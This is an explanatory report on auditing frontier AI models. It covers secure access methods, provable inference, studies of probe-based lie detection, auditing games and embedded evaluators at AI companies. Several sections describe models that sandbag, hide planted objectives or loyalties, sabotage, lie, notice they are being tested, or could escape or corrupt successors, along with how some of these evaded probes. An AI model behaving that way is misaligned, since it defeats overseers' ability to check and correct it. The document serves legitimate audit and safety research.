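The security concern is real, but it is a better argument for strict controls than for limiting auditors to black-box access. Stolen credentials and unclosed accounts are problems at every level of access, and people can attack a model's safeguards with prompts alone. The reply about internal testing is weaker, because an audit is meant to check whether those tests are sound. How much more auditors find with deeper access is a separate, empirical question.

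Hurel and colleagues propose matching controls to risk. They rate the severity of each risk for each type of access, then assign technical, procedural and contractual measures to the developer, the auditor or both. They borrow principles from ordinary computer security, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. For example, an auditor who has to read one layer's activations for a week would get an account that covers only that layer and closes when the week ends. The ratings are based on expert judgement gathered in workshops, not on a count of actual leaks from auditors.

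### Research APIs and clean rooms

A research API lets an auditor send a model a prompt along with a further request, such as for the probabilities of the output tokens, the activations of one layer, or a fine-tuning run on supplied examples. The developer's machines carry out the request, send back only the agreed values, and keep any fine-tuned version. NDIF already offers much of this for open-weight models.

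Letting an auditor run experiments on the developer's copy of a model takes little computing power beyond the experiments themselves, though someone has to build and secure the service. The results prove nothing by themselves, because the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the stated model, returned the true values and ignored what the auditor was asking. The developer takes a risk too, because a single activation vector reveals the width of a layer, which some companies treat as a trade secret. Developers have sold parts of this access on commercial models, including fine-tuning and some token probabilities, but they have generally not shared activations from closed frontier models outside the company.

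An auditor can examine the model where it is held, in a supervised clean room. The developer or a neutral host sets up computers with no outside connection, loads the weights, and lets named auditors run their own code. Staff inspect whatever the auditors want to take out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for sensitive information in general, in which the company shows it on site to part of the audit team under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, the paper suggests that an AI model could summarise or analyse it, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

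A clean room can protect weights well because they are so large. If only 100 MB of results can leave the room each day, smuggling out a 1 TB model in them would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. This limit doesn't protect trade secrets, since a training recipe can fit on one page or in an auditor's memory, so for those the developer relies on the agreement and on choosing people it trusts.

The auditor's questions are less safe, because the auditor has to enter them on a machine that the developer may control and could use to record them. A neutral host reduces this risk but adds another party that has to be trusted. Clean rooms need almost no extra computing, but travel, supervision and inspection take up scarce testing time. Outside evaluators have worked inside frontier companies, so the basic arrangement is feasible, although not all of that work was done under such strict conditions.

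### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets the other party check what software is running inside. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a hash of each piece of software the machine loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software. The chip signs the hashes with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. A separate keyserver compares them with those of the approved software and releases the decryption keys only if the hashes match.

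Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes an early design of this kind, which the company studied with the security firm Pattern Labs. Most of the software that serves Claude stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it freely. A small program called the loader receives encrypted prompts and weights, decrypts them, passes them to the AI chips and encrypts the answer. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, a requirement meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

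This mechanism is meant to protect weights from theft and prompts from unauthorized access, but an audit could use it too. An auditor would also want to review the code, since approval by Anthropic's engineers protects only Anthropic. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers.

Attestation shows which code is running, but not that it is free of bugs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that users still have to trust the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and trust that nobody can infer the contents from side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing or power use. Song is promoting a rival method, but Anthropic concedes a similar point. Not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection, and ways of sharing encrypted memory between a server and its AI chips are not yet well established. For now, Anthropic's design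 relies on cloud companies to secure the building and the software that separates virtual machines from each other.

The method has a small overhead. Song cites figures for an H100 showing that it reduces throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 percent with one. The method doesn't cover Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that uses them might have to move its model to other hardware for the audit.

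Some smaller providers already sell enclave-based inference, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it is testing the technique (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Miller also reports that the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs all its inference in enclaves. An enclave protects only what is inside it, so a prompt can still leak from an app or reseller that handles it on the way. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a closed frontier model inside an enclave.

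### A secret test on secret weights

Suppose an auditor has 500 unpublished questions about attacking power grids, and a developer has a closed model with 1 TB of weights. They agree to run the test on a cloud company's enclave. Together they write a program that loads the weights, runs the model on the questions, grades the answers and sends out only the agreed results. Both sides read the code and record its fingerprint. The table shows what each party can see from then on.

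| Step | Developer | Auditor | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side encrypts its own files and uploads them | Its weights | Its questions | Two encrypted files |
| The enclave starts and sends its signed fingerprint | The fingerprint, which it checks | The fingerprint, which it checks | That a program has started |
| Each side sends its key to the enclave | Its own key | Its own key | Encrypted messages |
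| The program decrypts both files and runs the test | Nothing | Nothing | Running time and the amount of data |
| The program sends out the results | The overall score | The score, and each answer in encrypted form that only the auditor can open | Encrypted messages |
| The enclave erases its memory | Confirmation | Confirmation, and a fingerprint of the weights it tested | That the program has ended |

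The developer might worry that someone could use the answers to smuggle out the model's weights. The program can prevent this by capping the length of each answer. At 2,000 tokens per answer and about four bytes per token, a run of 500 answers comes to 4 MB, so removing the whole model would take 250,000 runs. The auditor needs the full answers and not just a score, because the grader could be faulty.

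The auditor also needs evidence that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the public uses, because a developer could upload a safer version. The fingerprint of the weights helps only if the auditor can compare it with one from the production servers. The developer would have to run those servers in enclaves too, or prove in some other way which weights they use.

This arrangement suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended investigation. If an odd answer makes the auditor want to read the activations, the two sides have to agree on a new program. Agents are even harder to audit this way because they need tools and a sandbox, which must either fit inside the enclave or communicate with it.

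Keeping the test questions secret can also make the process less fair. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before an auditor publishes, but a developer that sees only a score can't object to a badly written question. The auditor could disclose some of the questions after the test and retire them, but each audit would then use up part of the test set.

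Encryption may eventually protect the questions without special hardware. The company Belfort runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts that stay encrypted, so the server can't read the question or the answer. Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a limit of 513 tokens per request, including at most 128 for the prompt. That is enough for some quiz questions but far too little for an agent.

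### Proving which model answered

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced each answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. After answering a prompt, it supplies a proof that those weights generated the answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware.

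Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose that a provider multiplies matrices A and B, each with 8,192 rows and columns, and reports the result C. The multiplication takes about 550 billion individual products. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

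A(Br) = Cr.

This check takes about 200 million multiplications, and a wrong C almost always fails it. Modern proof systems use related but more elaborate methods, and work on cryptographic commitments so that the checker never handles the matrices.

The provider still has to do a lot of extra work to construct the proof. In 2024, zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still described cryptographic methods as infeasible for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

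*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, and a checker with 24 processor threads verifies it in about 17 seconds. The reported overhead per GPU, compared with running the same model normally, is about 72 times, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

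An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every reply a popular service gives, but an auditor needs only a sample. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of its replies, checking 59 random replies would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At FlashProve's speed, proving 59 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about nine minutes. The auditor could collect the replies as an ordinary customer and ask for the proofs afterwards, when the provider can no longer change the replies.

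However, FlashProve can't yet support this check on a typical commercial service. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, so its results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. A proof needs exact results, so FlashProve proves a version of the model rebuilt in whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that this version's top choice for the next token differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8 or 9.4 percent of positions, depending on the text. If the differences were independent, even at the lower rate the two versions would match on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check unless it served the whole-number version to customers.

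By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, which most chatbots use, or detects when someone has cut a reply short.

Two other systems from November 2026 address some of these problems. Solberg's Sable proves whole replies, including the sampling and where the model stops. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token proof on a 32-billion-parameter model costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable does not hide the weights completely, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal those of a closed model, so Solberg recommends it for auditors of open-weight models.

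Song's FlashProve-Next, which has no connection with Anthropic, works with ordinary decimal arithmetic and proves only random samples of the computation. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth of the work takes about 6.6 times as much proving. Song has run the full method only on a very small model (0.6 billion parameters), where producing the proof took about 103 times as long as producing the answer.

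These systems may also contain errors. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. No formal tool has checked the program that generates the proofs. A bug there shouldn't make a false claim pass a sound checker, but it could leak information about the weights, so it is a greater risk to developers than to auditors.

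Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which is a fair description. There is no published run of any of the three systems on a closed frontier model. A proof also doesn't show that a model is safe, but it can help an auditor by linking the model that passed the tests to the one customers get.

### How far current practice falls short

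Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Depending on the audit's scope, auditors could examine model internals, training processes, governance records and the company's use of computing power, and could interview staff.

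The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so it calls for research and pilot projects. Its many contributors include Casper and staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out audits or want more of them. Their interests may have influenced its recommendations, as Google's support may have influenced the RUSI paper. The two papers nevertheless agree that auditors should have deeper access than most get today, with security controls to match.

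The rules don't settle how deep an auditor's access should go. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model internals where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that there is no agreement on what counts as sufficient. Most companies negotiate separate contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and some allow almost no outside access to unreleased models.

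The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that secure auditing falls short of what is possible. This view carries some weight because the paper's more than 100 contributors include staff of leading AI companies, which would have to open their models. The Consensus also lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority, but much of the gap could be closed without new research. A clean room needs no new cryptography or special chips, and companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms. Enclaves need more engineering before they can hold a frontier model and an agent's tools, and proofs of inference need a way to cover the arithmetic that companies use.

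## Does an auditor gain more from model access, data or computing power?

Developers are reluctant to grant deep access to a model, so auditors need to know how much it would help them and whether anything else could replace it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Extra queries helped more than extra access for measuring a pattern in a model's outputs, such as unequal treatment of two groups. Some access to the model's internals helped most for catching dishonest answers. Results were more mixed for auditing games, in which people or AI agents search a model for a planted problem.

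### How to compare the three resources

Goyal and colleagues replace the human auditor with a probe, in this case a small neural network. It receives whatever information the auditor could get and produces the audit's result. The researchers train it on examples with known answers and score it on new ones. They repeat this for many combinations of three resources:

- Access starts with the model's output, then adds the scores or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers between input and output, beginning with the one closest to the output.
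- Data is the number of queries.
- Compute is the number of parameters in the probe.

They run each combination 64 times with different random choices, then plot the scores as a contour map. Each line joins combinations that give the same audit quality. A sloping line means an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If a line runs parallel to the access axis, for example, more access makes no difference there.

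For fairness, the score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimates and the true values. If two models have true gaps of 0.10 and 0.20 and the probe estimates them as 0.13 and 0.19, the errors are 0.03 and 0.01, so the MAE is 0.02.

The other two audits use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For lie detection, this is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When lies are rare, even a detector with a high score can raise many false alarms. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90 percent of lies while flagging 5 percent of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

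### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on synthetic data and gave a probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate of this gap. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more model access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

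This makes sense because the outputs already contain everything that defines the gap. An auditor could estimate it without a probe, by subtracting one group's average from the other's. If answers split about evenly between yes and no, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.50 with two queries per group and 0.10 with 50. The benefit of a larger probe may partly reflect the study's design, because the probe's input grew with the number of queries, and at 100 queries the smaller probes had only one or two neurons per layer.

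The second audit checks whether a developer is reporting the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. The substitute had the opposite answer but similar confidence, so it looked plausible.

When the probe saw only the yes-or-no answer, it stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. On average, seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, though some combinations did better. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and probe size rarely mattered.

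The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. But the simulated developer passed on everything the model had computed for the substitute input, whereas a more careful developer could forge activations to match the auditor's query. Goyal and colleagues expect forgery to be harder but did not test it. If proofs of inference became practical, they could rule out substituted inputs without revealing any activations.

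### One hidden layer or 3,000 transcripts

The third audit looks for lies by four open-weight language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets that statement right when it isn't told to. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

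| Transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer therefore helped the probe slightly more than using 30 times as many transcripts, and the probe did best with both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. A developer could share only the activations of the layer closest to the output, and the auditor would lose very little on this test.

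The results behind these averages differ widely between models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, extra data could also make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that set a minimum level of access by testing one model could easily get it wrong for another.

### Unfamiliar lies

The probe did much worse on three kinds of lie that were not in its training data. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chooses a different answer from its usual one, again under pressure to avoid harm. In the third, it claims the opposite of its earlier description of itself.

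With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For the changed answers, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

More data or model access sometimes made the probes worse. With more than about 560 transcripts, probes with access to hidden layers generally kept improving on familiar lies but declined on new ones. For the changed answers, probes did best with the reply's word probabilities and got slightly worse as they gained access to hidden layers. Using larger probes improved results slightly, by 0.03 on average.

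Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe overfitted, learning details specific to its training examples. It may have partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, rather than the lie itself. An auditor rarely knows which kind of lie to expect, so varied training examples may be more useful than thousands of similar ones. This is still a guess, because the study did not vary the mix of lies used in training.

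### What "compute" leaves out

The largest lie-detection probe has about 30,000 parameters per block, which is tiny compared with the models it examines. The finding that compute matters little for detecting lies therefore applies only to probe size, and an auditor can't use it to decide how many GPU-hours to buy. An auditor's computing budget also covers long agent tests, repeated attempts and fine-tuning, none of which Goyal and colleagues varied.

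The scores are lower bounds, since a better probe or a different method might score higher with the same resources. However, the contour maps show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so their scores are somewhat higher than an auditor should expect from a single run.

The method also requires full access and known answers, which an outside auditor of a closed model usually lacks. The fairness and manipulation results come from classifiers that take only five numbers as input, and none of the language models is a closed frontier model, so the exact exchange rates may not apply to one.

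### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. This resembles a real investigation more than training a probe does, because the second team usually has no labelled examples of the problem.

In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found it, and the team limited to API access failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more.

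The training data may have mattered as much as the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes AI agents that replayed the game. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the earlier tools for reading internals worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, back to the training data.

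The replays also show that compute can help in ways that probe size doesn't measure. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of winning, would include at least one win about 43 percent of the time, so repetition alone could explain the gain if the pooling step recognised the right answer. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

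A newer tool reduces the need for training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which turns activations into readable text. Agents using it can win without the training data, though they usually fail. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts their win rate at 12 to 15 percent, four to five times that of the comparison methods.

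Access to models' internals was not enough to detect sandbagging reliably in one auditing game. A sandbagging model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, but missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models. The opposing team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and had added harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that set off the probes.

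The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and correctly classified two of the five. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagger. This kind of training is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, because it sometimes improved benign models too, and a higher score therefore did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

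An auditor needs less access when the model doesn't hide the problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, three of which sometimes openly sabotaged Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the clearest evidence. In this test, expert attention mattered more than access to the models' internals.

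### When prompts beat internal tools

The result of a single game depends heavily on the planted problem and the team. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It tested an AI investigator with 13 different sets of tools and allowed ten guesses per model. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. With the best tool, it did so 58 percent of the time. That tool has a second model write varied passages, which the model being tested then continues as plain text.

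Internal tools gave smaller gains. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The investigator followed false leads from some tools, and in other cases had useful evidence but failed to interpret it.

This result need not conflict with the lie-detection result, because the tasks are different. Goyal and colleagues' probe learns from labelled examples and only has to sort replies into lies and honest answers. The AuditBench investigator first has to work out what might be wrong, and varied prompts are a good way to do that. The best tool also requires the auditor to send the model raw text without the usual chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

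### Where the evidence agrees

On some tasks, internal access helps most when the auditor has few queries. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, access to a hidden layer added about 0.19 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 720 small models that each followed a hidden decision rule. With three example decisions, the best internal tool improved predictions of a model's other decisions by about 10 percentage points. With ten examples, the gain was about 4 to 5 points. If a model truthfully explained its decisions, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. Goyal and colleagues' other two audits did not follow this pattern. In the audit for fairness gaps, access helped mainly when a fairly small probe had many queries. In the audit for swapped answers, extra queries helped more when the probe had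 deeper access.

The studies also agree that extra material doesn't always help. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave AI auditors either a real codebase or records of the target model's past behaviour. In tests for reward hacking, auditors elicited less cheating with the codebase in two of the four auditor-target pairs, and more with the records in all four. But a short description of the test the records came from had most of the same effect. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours tested.

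All the game results depend on how researchers plant the problem in the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One tool that examines a model's internals had given no reliable benefit in the original study, but after retraining it tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most. A tool that fails on a damaged test model might therefore work on a normal one, so rankings of audit tools are provisional.

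Training data and permission to fine-tune the model are also worth negotiating for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that checking training data could reveal a hidden loyalty that questioning the model missed unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured. Fine-tuning was the sandbagging team's most effective detection method, and auditors can do it through a research API.

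## What have outside evaluators been able to do inside AI companies?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they can study internal records and talk to staff as well as test models. The most substantial result so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The public can't see most of the evidence behind that assessment, and the largest placements at OpenAI are too recent to have produced reports.

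### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Outside evaluators used to see a model mainly in the last days before its release. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview with an Anthropic employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could then edit it.

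Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. By release, a misaligned model could already have started running without permission or corrupted the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Google's Argon model misbehaved much less than earlier models in Apollo's tests, but it also wrote more often about being tested, and once greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo was therefore less confident that the improvement was real.

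Evaluators who work inside a company can also study how a model developed. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine the tasks and rewards used in training, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way) and the company's response to warning signs. If a model learned to cheat halfway through training and later learned to hide it, the final version might pass every test, while an earlier checkpoint would still cheat openly.

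Apollo points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. But this doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have noticed the danger before OpenAI's own staff did. Two short placements earlier in 2026 are better evidence of what embedded evaluators can do. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

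### What the companies promised

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models. Embedded evaluators were to be the first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's commitment as "stronger independent, third-party assessment" of its models and safety practices.

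Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with a pledge that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September. In Anthropic's paraphrase, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

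A company could satisfy the accord's wording by giving one auditor a week of API access. Altman's pledge of employee-like access is much more demanding, because an ordinary employee can read internal messages and speak to colleagues without asking first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers it plausible that OpenAI's programme fulfils the accord, but not that it fulfils Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the evaluators in the programme, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its terms of access are "not comparable" to those of an employee.

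### Five arrangements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part.

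| Evaluator | People and length | Access and equipment | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; the first study took 11 weeks | Internal tools and systems, company hardware, workspace, free tokens | Its own conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | EconoTimes, METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, tools and compute | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Apollo Research, Mowshowitz |
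| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; headcount unclear | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, on-site devices and compute | One report, without results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce |
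| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Mowshowitz |

The evaluators have different jobs. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire's findings could make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about how safe they are.

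METR will set its own priorities and choose its own experiments at OpenAI, but the first phase covers only one run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. Finding no problems in that run would be weak evidence about other runs, which may use different tasks and rewards. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

The companies supply the computing power, which spares the evaluators a large cost, but an evaluator who needs more for an unexpected line of inquiry may have to ask the company being assessed. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI.

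### METR's findings at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does part of the work. If each model helps to build the next, progress could become too fast for people outside the company, or even inside it, to check.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it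 relied on Anthropic's scores for them. About nine of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so the study is an imperfect guide to what METR's team can do now.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. It is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

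The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4.

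METR subjectively attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

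METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The company's public risk report in August said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

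METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Black-box tests of the released models could not have revealed this difference between the two versions of the report.

### Who decides what the public can read?

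Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it (quoted by Brinsa).

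On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland operations, replied in a letter of 4 December, refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White argued that the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

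Anthropic once had even broader rights over METR's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The likely reason for the heavier redactions in the later study is that it drew on training metrics and interviews, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. As evaluators get deeper access, more of their best evidence will be information that a company wants to keep from its competitors.

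OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

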